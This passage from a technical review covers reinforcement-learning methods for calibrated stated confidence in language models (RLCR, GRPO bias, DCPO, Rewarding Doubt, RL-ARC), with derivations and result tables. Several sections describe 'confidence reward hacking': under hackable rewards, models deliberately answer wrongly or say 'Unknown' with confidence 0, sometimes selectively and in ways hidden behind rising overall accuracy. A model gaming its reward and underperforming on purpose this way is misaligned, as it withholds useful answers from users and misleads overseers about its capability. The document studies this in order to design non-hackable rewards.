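The second term doesn't depend on c, and the first is smallest at c = p, so the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is −log c for a correct answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one. The derivative of the average penalty with respect to c is (1 − p) ÷ (1 − c) − p ÷ c, which is zero only at c = p.

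Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. The table shows the average penalties for an answer with a 60% chance of being correct.

| Stated confidence | Squared error | Logarithmic penalty | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.40 | infinite | 0.40 |

Under the first two rules, a model gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting its actual confidence, but under absolute error it does best by claiming certainty whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong.

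The two proper rules differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. A wrong answer with confidence 0.99 receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. At 0.9999, the Brier penalty is still just under 1, while the logarithmic penalty doubles to 9.2 and keeps growing without limit as confidence approaches 1.

### When the model also chooses the answer

Proper scoring rules come from forecasting, and a weather forecaster can't influence whether it rains. A language model chooses its answer as well as its confidence, so it can make its own success easier to predict. If it writes gibberish and states a confidence of 0, its prediction is exactly right and its Brier penalty is 0. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of success has an average penalty of 0.24. The logarithmic score has the same flaw, so a model trained on either score alone does best by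 making sure that it is wrong.

Damani and colleagues repair this by adding the ordinary reward for a correct answer. Their method is called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), and its reward is

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − (confidence − outcome)²

The average of the first part is p. Subtracting the average Brier penalty gives

expected reward = p − p × (1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)²

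For any answer, the best confidence is c = p, because any other value makes the last term larger. With honest confidence, the expected reward is p², so the best answer is the one most likely to be correct. An answer with p = 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, and one with p = 0.3 earns 0.09. Damani and colleagues prove a theorem made up of these two claims about the best confidence and the best answer.

The result depends on the balance between the correctness reward and the Brier penalty. If the penalty counts double, the expected reward at honest confidence is p − 2p × (1 − p), or 2p² − p. For every p between 0 and 0.5, this is negative and therefore less than the 0 earned by a certainly wrong answer with confidence 0. The table compares four rewards at honest confidence.

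| Chance of being correct | Brier penalty alone | Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | Correctness minus twice Brier | Correctness minus log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Only the RLCR column increases from each row to the next. With the logarithmic penalty, an answer that is more likely right than wrong can still get a lower reward than a deliberately wrong one.

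Damani and colleagues show that other proper scoring rules can replace the Brier score if they are bounded. The reward for correctness must be at least as large as the most by which the penalty for a right answer can exceed the penalty for a wrong answer at the same confidence c. For the Brier score this difference is (1 − c)² − c² = 1 − 2c, which is at most 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic score the difference grows without limit as c approaches 0, so no fixed reward is enough.

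The theorem shows which response is best, but not how strong the incentive to improve is. Raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.1 to the ordinary correctness reward but only 0.03 to the RLCR reward. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 to the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore rewards improvement less than RLVR does on questions the model usually gets wrong, and more on questions it usually gets right. In the experiments of Damani and colleagues, this did not noticeably reduce overall accuracy.

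### Conditions for a reward that can't be hacked

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out which rewards rule out answering wrongly on purpose, a strategy they call confidence reward hacking. They consider any reward that gives f(c) for a correct answer with confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one. For RLCR, f(c) is 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) is −c².

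Honest confidence is optimal only if a small change in c makes no difference to the average reward when c equals p. Writing f′ and g′ for the slopes of the two functions, this means

c × f′(c) + (1 − c) × g′(c) = 0

At a confidence of 0.8, for example, correct answers are four times as common as wrong ones, so as confidence rises, the reward for a wrong answer must fall four times as fast as the reward for a correct one rises. Tan and colleagues show that a reward is safe if it meets this condition and two others. Higher confidence must never reduce the reward for a correct answer or increase the reward for a wrong one. And as confidence approaches 0, a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one.

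Rewards usually fail on the last of these. The expected reward at honest confidence rises with p at a rate of f(p) − g(p), so a higher chance of success always increases it if a correct answer earns more than a wrong one at the same confidence. Since f never falls and g never rises, we only need to check this at confidence 0. With RLCR, both rewards are 0 there. If the Brier penalty is doubled, a correct answer at confidence 0 earns 1 − 2 = −1, less than the 0 for a wrong answer.

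The ordinary correctness reward also passes, but only in what Tan and colleagues call the weak sense. It never gives a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one, but every stated confidence gets the same reward, so honest confidence is only tied for best. Under a strictly non-hackable reward, honest confidence is the only optimum. If the model must choose from a fixed set of numbers, such as whole percentages, its best choice is, under mild assumptions, one of the two numbers on either side of the true probability.

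These conditions also connect stated confidence to the abstention thresholds of Kalai and colleagues. Imagine that a model faces the same question at every threshold between 0 and 1. If it states a confidence of 0.6, it answers at all thresholds below 0.6 and abstains at all those above. Its reward is the sum of the scores, with a weight w(t) for each threshold:

f(c) = integral of w(t) from 0 to c

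g(c) = −(integral of w(t) × t ÷ (1 − t) from 0 to c)

Each threshold t below c contributes w(t) × (p − t) ÷ (1 − t) to the average reward. The contributions are positive up to t = p and negative above it, so the total is highest when c = p. That maximum is never negative, so giving up can't earn more than an honest attempt.

A weight of 2(1 − t) in these formulas gives exactly the RLCR reward, so RLCR is equivalent to averaging the penalised quiz over all thresholds, with less weight on the high ones, where mistakes are penalised heavily. Equal weights give f(c) = c and g(c) = c + log(1 − c), which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. Two groups, one led by Jiayun Wu and the other by Sean Wu, had already built rewards from thresholds in this way. Tan and colleagues prove that every weakly non-hackable reward has this form, plus a constant for correct answers and an equal or smaller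 one for wrong answers.

### What models learned under hackable rewards

Tan and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards. Brier-2 is the correctness reward minus twice the Brier penalty, and Log-1 is the correctness reward minus the logarithmic penalty. In HotpotQA-Modified, they randomly removed two of each question's source texts, so the model sometimes lacked the evidence it needed. BigMath and DeepMath-103K are collections of maths problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

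| Training reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, medium | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 32.3 | 41.9 |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Log penalty only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Brier-2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| Log-1 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 27.5 | 0.0 |
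| RLCR | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 31.2 | 39.8 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1 | 40.0 | 19.2 | 31.7 | 29.2 |

With a proper scoring rule as the only reward, the model gave almost no correct answers on any dataset. On HotpotQA-Modified, Brier-2 and Log-1 reduced accuracy more on hard questions than on easy ones. The Brier-2 model kept 84% of the correctness-only model's accuracy on easy questions but only 46% on hard ones, and the Log-1 model kept 32% and 10%. This fits the theory, because giving up yields a higher expected reward only when the chance of success is below 0.5 for Brier-2 or about 0.65 for Log-1, and hard questions fall below those thresholds more often. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0.

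Selective hacking can be hard to notice. Tan and colleagues point out that overall accuracy may still rise during training while the model gives up on some questions. A developer who saw only overall accuracy would have no reason to suspect the reward.

The thresholds alone don't predict the maths results. Brier-2 barely affected accuracy on hard BigMath problems, although the model solved only about a third of them. This may be because the average combines problems the model nearly always solves with others it almost never solves, and giving up on the second kind barely lowers accuracy. On DeepMath, the same reward reduced accuracy to zero even on easy problems, although the correctness-only model solved 53% of them. The model may have solved far fewer of them early in training, when giving up would have been the better policy. Once all responses to a question are wrong and have confidence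 0, they earn the same reward, and the algorithm has nothing left to learn from. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when hacking occurs.

A non-hackable reward doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. The hybrid reached 29.2% accuracy on hard DeepMath problems, compared with 41.9% for the correctness reward, and the gap was wider on easy ones (33.1% against 53.1%). The hybrid gives a weaker incentive than RLCR to improve on difficult questions. At p = 0.3, the expected reward rises with p at a rate of 0.36 under the hybrid, 0.6 under RLCR and 1 under the correctness reward. The weaker incentive may have slowed learning, though the accuracies alone can't establish the cause.

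A logarithmic penalty can work if it is small enough. Tan and colleagues multiplied it by 1/log 202, or about 0.19, which makes the reward non-hackable for confidences above 1/203. Their model's accuracy stayed close to the correctness-only model's on all four datasets. Keeping stated confidences between 1/203 and 202/203 would remove the remaining loophole. Shuford, Albert and Massengill described a similar truncated logarithmic rule in 1966, in a paper on measuring the probabilities people assign to answers.

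It is debatable whether giving up on a hard question should always count as hacking. Under Brier-2, "Unknown" with confidence 0 is the best response whenever the chance of success is below 0.5. A model should also give up in those cases in the quiz of Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 0.5. But in the quiz, someone chose the threshold and stated it in the prompt, whereas under Brier-2 it is a side effect of the weights, and the user loses a best guess that might have been useful with an honest confidence of 0.4. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model without enough information should say so with full confidence or speculate with a confidence near 0.

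### Rewards that lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence

All strictly non-hackable rewards have the same optimum, but they penalise deviations from it differently. Under RLCR, the expected loss from stating c instead of p is (c − p)², which is the same whether the model overstates or understates its confidence by a given amount. Other rewards penalise one error more than the other. Tan and colleagues arrange a series of these from lenient towards overconfidence to lenient towards underconfidence. The table shows the expected loss for an answer with a 60% chance of being correct.

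| Reward | Loss from stating 0.4 | Loss from stating 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.043 | 0.065 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.038 | 0.077 |

The names with numbers refer to two adjustable families of rewards, in which a higher number means a stronger lean. As the number increases, the Overconfidence rewards approach the plain correctness reward. Tan and colleagues therefore place the plain correctness reward at the overconfident end, even though it doesn't penalise either kind of error.

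If training always found the exact optimum, it would not matter whether a reward penalized overconfidence and underconfidence unequally, because a model would state 0.6 under every reward in the table except the first. In practice, training stops before the optimum, and a small model may not be able to represent its chance of success accurately. The kind of error that the reward penalizes less should therefore be more common.

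The experimental results are mostly consistent with this. Tan and colleagues measured the difference between accuracy and average confidence for Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and the small Gemma 4 E2B. Models trained with rewards nearer the overconfident end tended to be more overconfident. On BigMath, the correctness-only reward produced the most overconfident model, and Overconfidence-1000 was only slightly better. RLCR and the hybrid both produced well-calibrated models. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses were counted as wrong because their format was invalid. A developer who considers overconfident mistakes especially harmful could choose a reward from the other end of the range, ideally after checking its effect on accuracy, given the hybrid's results on DeepMath.

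### How GRPO can distort a sound reward

Even with a proper scoring rule, the training algorithm can make a model overconfident. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) used the logarithmic score as the reward to train models to predict partly random events, where the best possible forecast is a probability such as 0.7. The models couldn't influence the outcomes, which ruled out confidence reward hacking.

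Bereket and Leskovec compared GRPO with PPO, with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, and with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group. Their first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers. A minimal stand-in for a language model learned to choose one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether turning down a gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in human cells, and the reward came from laboratory data.

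| Algorithm | ECE, artificial questions | AUROC, artificial questions | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the artificial questions, GRPO moved every prediction to 0.01 if the true rate was below 0.5 and to 0.99 if it was above. This also made the ranking worse, because the model gave a 60% event the same prediction as a 90% one. Accuracy, counting any prediction above 0.5 as "yes", was almost the same for all four algorithms, so a developer who tracked only that would have missed the problem.

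The cause is the division by the standard deviation. All predictions in a group concern the same event, so they share one outcome. Suppose the predictions lie close to some value c, and one of them is higher by a small amount d. With the Brier reward, the outcome "yes" gives that prediction an advantage of about 2(1 − c) × d over the group average, and "no" gives it a disadvantage of about 2c × d. The event happens with probability p, so the average push is

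p × 2(1 − c) × d − (1 − p) × 2c × d = 2(p − c) × d

This is zero at c = p and points towards p from either side. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is about 2(1 − c) × s after "yes" and 2c × s after "no", where s is the standard deviation of the predictions. The factors 2(1 − c) and 2c cancel, which leaves

p × d/s − (1 − p) × d/s = (2p − 1) × d/s

The formula no longer depends on the prediction c. If p is 0.7, the push is upwards at every value of c, even 0.9, and if p is 0.3, it is always downwards. The logarithmic reward gives the same result because its slopes cancel in the same way. A proper scoring rule works by making the penalty for a wrong prediction grow at the right rate as confidence increases. The division removes that information and leaves only whether higher predictions did better or worse than lower ones.

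Bereket and Leskovec derive a more general approximation than 2p − 1, in which the rewards after "yes" and after "no" each have their own divisor, and evaluate the bias numerically. The shorter formula, which they don't derive themselves, follows from theirs when the predictions in a group lie close together. It also matches their experiment, where GRPO's predictions went to one extreme or the other depending on which side of 0.5 the true rate was. They find hardly any bias when predictions are spread evenly over the whole range, so the distortion develops as the model settles on a value and then reinforces itself. They found a similar bias in calculations with the Brier reward, but their training runs used only the logarithmic one.

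For question answering, the effect depends on how much the responses in a group agree. If some are correct and others are wrong, they all share the same divisor, so dividing changes the size of the push on confidence but not its direction, at least if confidence is unrelated to correctness within the group. Groups in which every response is correct or every response is wrong cause the problem. Suppose that, on a set of questions the model can't tell apart, it always gives the same answer to each question and is right on 70% of them. Each group then has a single outcome, as with the random events, and training pushes confidence up however high it already is. Such groups become more common as training makes the model's answers more uniform. Dividing also magnifies small differences within these groups. If all 16 answers are correct and the stated confidences vary only between 0.88 and 0.92,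 dividing by the tiny spread makes the advantages as large as those for right and wrong answers in mixed groups.

Leaving out the division fixes the problem and takes no extra work. Liu and colleagues had already proposed this in 2025 as part of Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, because the division weights questions differently depending on their difficulty. Tan and colleagues left it out of all their training runs, so the division can't explain the differences they found between rewards.

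## What training on right and wrong answers has achieved

Damani and colleagues also left out the division by the standard deviation when they tested RLCR, whose reward is the correctness reward minus the Brier penalty. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both paragraphs needed for the answer for a third of the questions, one for another third, and neither for the rest, so the model could often only guess. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

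They compared this model with one trained by RLVR on the same questions, and with classifiers that judge the RLVR model's answers. Each classifier is another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on graded responses with either a logarithmic or a Brier penalty. Using a classifier requires training and running two large models. The main test used 1,000 HotpotQA questions, each with all the paragraphs needed to answer it. The last three columns are averages over six other datasets, two on maths and four on general knowledge, common sense and science.

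| Source of confidence | HotpotQA correct (%) | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets correct (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with logarithmic classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLVR with Brier classifier | 63.0 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 53.9 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

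RLCR reduced ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03, from 0.37 with RLVR. Its accuracy was 0.9 percentage points lower, well within the margin of error of about 3 points. The comparison is somewhat uneven because RLVR didn't train its model to state a confidence, and the researchers got one only by appending a request to the model's finished response. The classifiers are a stronger baseline, and they achieved most of the improvement on HotpotQA without changing the model that answers.

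RLCR's clearest advantage is in ranking answers on the other datasets, where its AUROC was 0.68, compared with at most 0.60 for the classifiers. Its average accuracy there was also 2.3 points higher than RLVR's, but nearly all of this came from the two maths datasets. On MATH500, for instance, the base model solved 46.8% of the problems, the RLVR model 38.6% and the RLCR model 45.4%, so RLCR mostly avoided the loss of accuracy that RLVR caused.

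The average ECE of 0.21 conceals large differences between datasets.

| Dataset | RLCR correct (%) | RLVR's ECE | RLCR's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| GPQA | 41.5 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH500 | 45.4 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K | 86.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The RLVR model was nearly always close to 100% confident, so its ECE is small on datasets where it is usually right. RLCR was much better calibrated on hard datasets, no better on GSM8K and worse on CommonsenseQA. Its accuracy was 12% on SimpleQA and 91% on CommonsenseQA, and average confidences of 0.46 and 0.61 would produce the ECE it had on each. The real averages may be further apart, since ECE counts both overconfidence and underconfidence.

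### RLCR on maths

Damani and colleagues also trained on 15,000 problems from Big-Math, all with numerical answers that software can check reliably. Here they added a version with a warm-up before reinforcement learning, in which they fine-tuned the model on 500 of the base model's own solutions, each followed by DeepSeek-R1's analysis of the solution's uncertainties. The maths results are averaged over three datasets and the other results over five.

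| Source of confidence | Maths correct (%) | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets correct (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 72.9 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| RLVR with logarithmic classifier | 72.9 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| RLVR with Brier classifier | 72.9 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| RLCR | 72.7 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| RLCR after warm-up | 72.2 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 43.8 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

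On maths, the classifiers matched RLCR's ECE and ranked answers better. RLCR caught up in ranking only after the warm-up, which reduced accuracy on the other datasets by about 7 points. Damani and colleagues read the responses and found that the model often identified the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. When they added a prompt instruction not to put arbitrary numbers there for non-maths questions, accuracy rose from 43.8% to 49.8%, though ECE also rose, from 0.18 to 0.21. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from a formatting habit the model had learned by training on numerical answers.

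They also tried the logarithmic penalty on HotpotQA. The penalty led Tan and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model to give up on many questions, but Damani and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model still answered 59.5% correctly, with an ECE of 0.07. They suspect that whether a model gives up depends on both the data and the model's size. A larger model is more likely to succeed early in training, so a genuine attempt earns more reward on average.

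### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) holds the answers fixed so that the model can't improve its score by deliberately answering wrongly. The model first answers a question. In a separate step, it reads the question and its answer and writes a whole number from 0 to 10 as its confidence. Only this number affects the reward, which makes the logarithmic score safe to use. The method keeps confidence slightly away from 0 and 1 so that the penalty stays finite.

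They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA with PPO.

| Source of confidence | Correct (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 63.1 | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Agreement among samples | 62.2 | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Probe | 59.3 | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Stated, after training | 63.1 | 0.023 | 0.859 |

After training, the stated number ranked answers better than agreement among samples did, and it takes far less computation to produce. The probe had a slightly lower ECE than the stated number, and its ECE was also lower on the other four models tested. The gap was small for Llama-3.1-8B (0.015 for the probe and 0.026 for the stated number) but large for Qwen-2.5-3B (0.019 and 0.148). The stated number ranked answers better than the probe on every model except Gemma-2-9B, where the two were nearly tied.

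The trained confidence partly carried over to multiple-choice questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but ECE stayed at about 0.29. The probe did worse than the trained confidence on both, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.54.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

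Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, train the answer and the confidence together but reward them separately. Their method, DCPO, computes one advantage from correctness, which it applies only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and another from the quality of the confidence, which it applies only to the confidence tokens. They trained Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode switched off, on the DeepScaleR collection of maths problems. The table's figures are averages over five sets of maths problems, most of them from competitions.

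| Training | Source of confidence | Correct (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Probability of the response | 60.4 | 0.25 |
| GRPO | Stated | 57.4 | 0.37 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5 | 0.14 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8 | 0.13 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that RLCR improves calibration but reduces accuracy, since it scored 3.9 points below GRPO. But most of that gap may come from asking the model to state its confidence, because this alone lowered GRPO's accuracy by 3 points, without any reward for calibration. DCPO's model also states its confidence and lost no accuracy, which suggests that training can prevent the loss.

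They explain the trade-off with a proof that the two goals pull the model's weights in opposite directions. Suppose a model is overconfident on average, and its more confident responses are also more often correct. It can lower its average confidence by writing those responses less often, but then it makes more mistakes. The proof compares the model's average confidence on a question with its average accuracy. It doesn't directly apply to RLCR, which scores each response against its own outcome and so rewards correct responses with high confidence the most. The theorem of Damani and colleagues doesn't show whether RLCR avoids the trade-off either, because it describes the best policy and not the path training takes to reach it.

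DCPO's reward for confidence also differs from RLCR's. It is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and this target:

target = λ × (share of the group that is correct) + (1 − λ) × (1 if this response is correct, otherwise 0)

The share of correct responses in the group is a steadier signal than a single outcome, and the second term lets the model distinguish better responses from worse ones to the same question. But absolute error isn't a proper scoring rule. If 60% of the responses to a question are correct and λ is 0.5, the target is 0.8 for correct responses and 0.3 for wrong ones. A model that can't tell correct responses from wrong ones does best by always stating 0.8, the more common target, although its chance of being right is 0.6. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training gives the right confidence under a strictly proper rule, but they don't use such a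 rule.

The mixed target worked better than either part alone. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.209 with only the group's share and 0.138 with only the individual outcome, but accuracy fell to 58.7% in the second case. Combining the two rewards again, without separating the tokens, gave 57.3% accuracy and an ECE of 0.258.

Damani and colleagues tried a similar separation and got the opposite result. They took a finished RLVR model and applied a Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but ECE on HotpotQA was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR, and AUROC was only 0.53. The results may differ because Ma and colleagues trained both parts together from the start. Damani and colleagues suggest that a finished RLVR model is a poor starting point because its outputs already vary less.

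DCPO also worked for programming. On LiveCodeBench v5, a set of coding problems, the model trained with DCPO solved 31.4%, compared with 32.0% for GRPO and 26.7% for RLCR. Its ECE was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for GRPO and 0.23 for RLCR.

### Thresholds in the prompt

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to train the behaviour that Kalai and colleagues recommend. Each prompt stated a threshold t, which varied at random between training examples, and the matching penalty for a wrong answer. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained this way on maths problems, but the threshold had little effect on its behaviour. It declined too many questions even at t = 0, when wrong answers carried no penalty, and was still overconfident at t = 1.

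Wu and colleagues then had the model state its confidence and let software apply the threshold afterwards. One version used RLCR's reward, which is an average over thresholds. Another put more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, which gives a bounded logarithmic penalty. The third option was to use the second network that PPO trains to predict the reward. Its prediction at the last token is already an estimate of the chance of success, and they call it a strong baseline.

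Their headline result compares the 4-billion-parameter model with GPT-5 on BeyondAIME, a set of difficult maths problems. The measure is the ratio of correct to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds, relative to the same ratio when the model answers everything. The small model's gain was 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, and GPT-5's was 0.207. This measure has a simpler form. A model that states confidence c answers at every threshold up to c, so each answer counts in proportion to its confidence, and

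gain = log(average confidence when correct ÷ average confidence when wrong)

With natural logarithms, the small model's confidence was about 2.2 times as high when it was right as when it was wrong, compared with about 1.2 times for GPT-5. The higher ratio means the small model better separated right answers from wrong ones, but not necessarily that it was better calibrated. A model that stated 4% confidence for right answers and 2% for wrong ones would have a ratio of 2 but be badly underconfident.

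The small model was trained on maths, but its calibration error on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, was similar to those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two large models from 2025. It answered far fewer questions correctly than they did, so it must have stated much lower confidence on average.

### Confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and a reward based only on the answer then encourages high confidence. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask for two numbers, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. Their reward is RLCR's reward minus an extra penalty:

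if correct: 0.4 × (answer confidence − reasoning confidence)²

if wrong: 0.15 × (reasoning confidence)²

The first part discourages high confidence in an answer when the model has low confidence in its reasoning, and the second discourages confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. Nobody grades the reasoning itself during training.

The extra penalty makes the reward slightly favour underconfidence over honest confidence. For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, the expected reward is highest at a reasoning confidence of 0.46 and an answer confidence of 0.57. The penalty never shifts the best answer confidence by more than about 0.03. A bias towards underconfidence could help on unfamiliar questions, where trained models usually remain overconfident.

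Lee and Lee trained several models on 30,000 Big-Math problems and also tested them on six datasets outside maths. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE on those datasets was 0.50 after RLVR, 0.20 after RLCR and 0.16 after RL-ARC. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.48, 0.22 and 0.17. RL-ARC was more accurate than RLCR by 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B. In their tests, the method of Wu and colleagues had an ECE of 0.22 with Qwen2.5-7B but 0.31 with Qwen3-8B.

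A control experiment helps explain these gains. Lee and Lee randomly shuffled the RL-ARC model's confidences among its answers, which keeps the overall distribution but breaks any link between a confidence and its answer. For Qwen2.5-7B outside maths, ECE rose only from 0.16 to 0.19, still slightly below RLCR's 0.20. Lee and Lee note that the real confidences did better than the shuffled ones, so a flatter distribution can't be the whole explanation. But most of the improvement over RLVR's 0.50 remained after shuffling, so it came from lower confidence in general. The AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance, is consistent with this.

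### How well RLCR's results hold up

Ma and colleagues ran RLCR themselves, as did Lee and Lee, so three groups have now compared it with training for correctness alone. The table shows results on tests similar to the training questions, all using the confidence that the models stated.

| Group | Model | Training questions | Correct, RLVR (%) | Correct, RLCR (%) | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
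| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0 | 62.1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 61.7 | 61.3 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 62.7 | 61.8 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math | 72.9 | 72.7 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math | 56.9 | 54.8 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Big-Math | 66.6 | 66.0 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
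| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | Big-Math | 59.5 | 52.1 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | DeepScaleR | 57.4 | 56.5 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

RLCR had a lower ECE in every row, so its basic effect is well supported. The well-known drop to 0.03 is the best of the eight results, and ECE more typically fell to between 0.1 and 0.3. Accuracy was also lower in every row, usually by less than 1 point. A loss that small is undetectable in a single experiment, but its consistency across rows suggests that RLCR slightly reduces accuracy on familiar questions. The Llama model lost more than 7 points of accuracy and had the smallest improvement in ECE.

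### Whether calibration needs reinforcement learning

Bani-Harouni and colleagues argue for reinforcement learning on the grounds that nobody can observe the true probability that an answer is correct, so supervised training would need artificial targets. But a proper scoring rule needs only the outcome, and supervised training can use one too. If the model chooses its confidence from a fixed list of numbers, software can calculate the average Brier penalty from the probability of each number:

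loss = sum over the numbers of (probability of the number) × (number − outcome)²

Suppose the model would state a confidence of 0.9 with probability 0.7 and 0.6 with probability 0.3. Its average Brier loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.675 if the answer is wrong and 0.055 if it is right. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning can reduce this loss directly, as *ConfTuner* (2025) does. Reinforcement learning with a Brier reward on the same fixed answers has the same average objective, but it estimates the direction of improvement from sampled confidences, which adds noise. Reinforcement learning is therefore unnecessary in principle when the confidence directly follows a fixed answer, as in *Rewarding Doubt*.

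Reinforcement learning becomes useful when the model writes an analysis before stating its confidence, because computing the exact loss would require averaging over every analysis the model might write. It is also needed if the same training is supposed to improve the answers.

In most of the experiments, supervised methods were good enough on familiar questions. Classifiers came close to RLCR on HotpotQA and ranked maths answers better than RLCR did. On TriviaQA, the probes of Bani-Harouni and colleagues had lower ECEs than the trained models' stated confidence, but the probe's ECE was higher on questions with several correct answers (0.11 against 0.08). Xie and colleagues reduced the ECE of Qwen3-4B to 0.034 with supervised fine-tuning.

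On unfamiliar questions, reinforcement learning has usually done better. Damani and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the model reasons about its uncertainty before stating a number, it has to keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy improves, and it can use the same internal features for answering and for judging the answer. When they took a finished RLVR model and applied reinforcement learning only to its analysis and confidence, it had an ECE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.57 on the six other datasets, about the same as the logarithmic classifier's 0.24 and 0.58. RLCR reached 0.21 and 0.68. Reinforcement learning therefore improved on the classifier only when the model learned to answer and to judge its answers together.

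Neither Damani and colleagues nor Bani-Harouni and colleagues made the most relevant comparison, which is with a model whose stated confidence was trained with a supervised proper scoring rule on the same questions. Their supervised baselines were separate classifiers and probes, which can't benefit from reasoning the model writes to judge its answer.

### Several answers, long answers and agents

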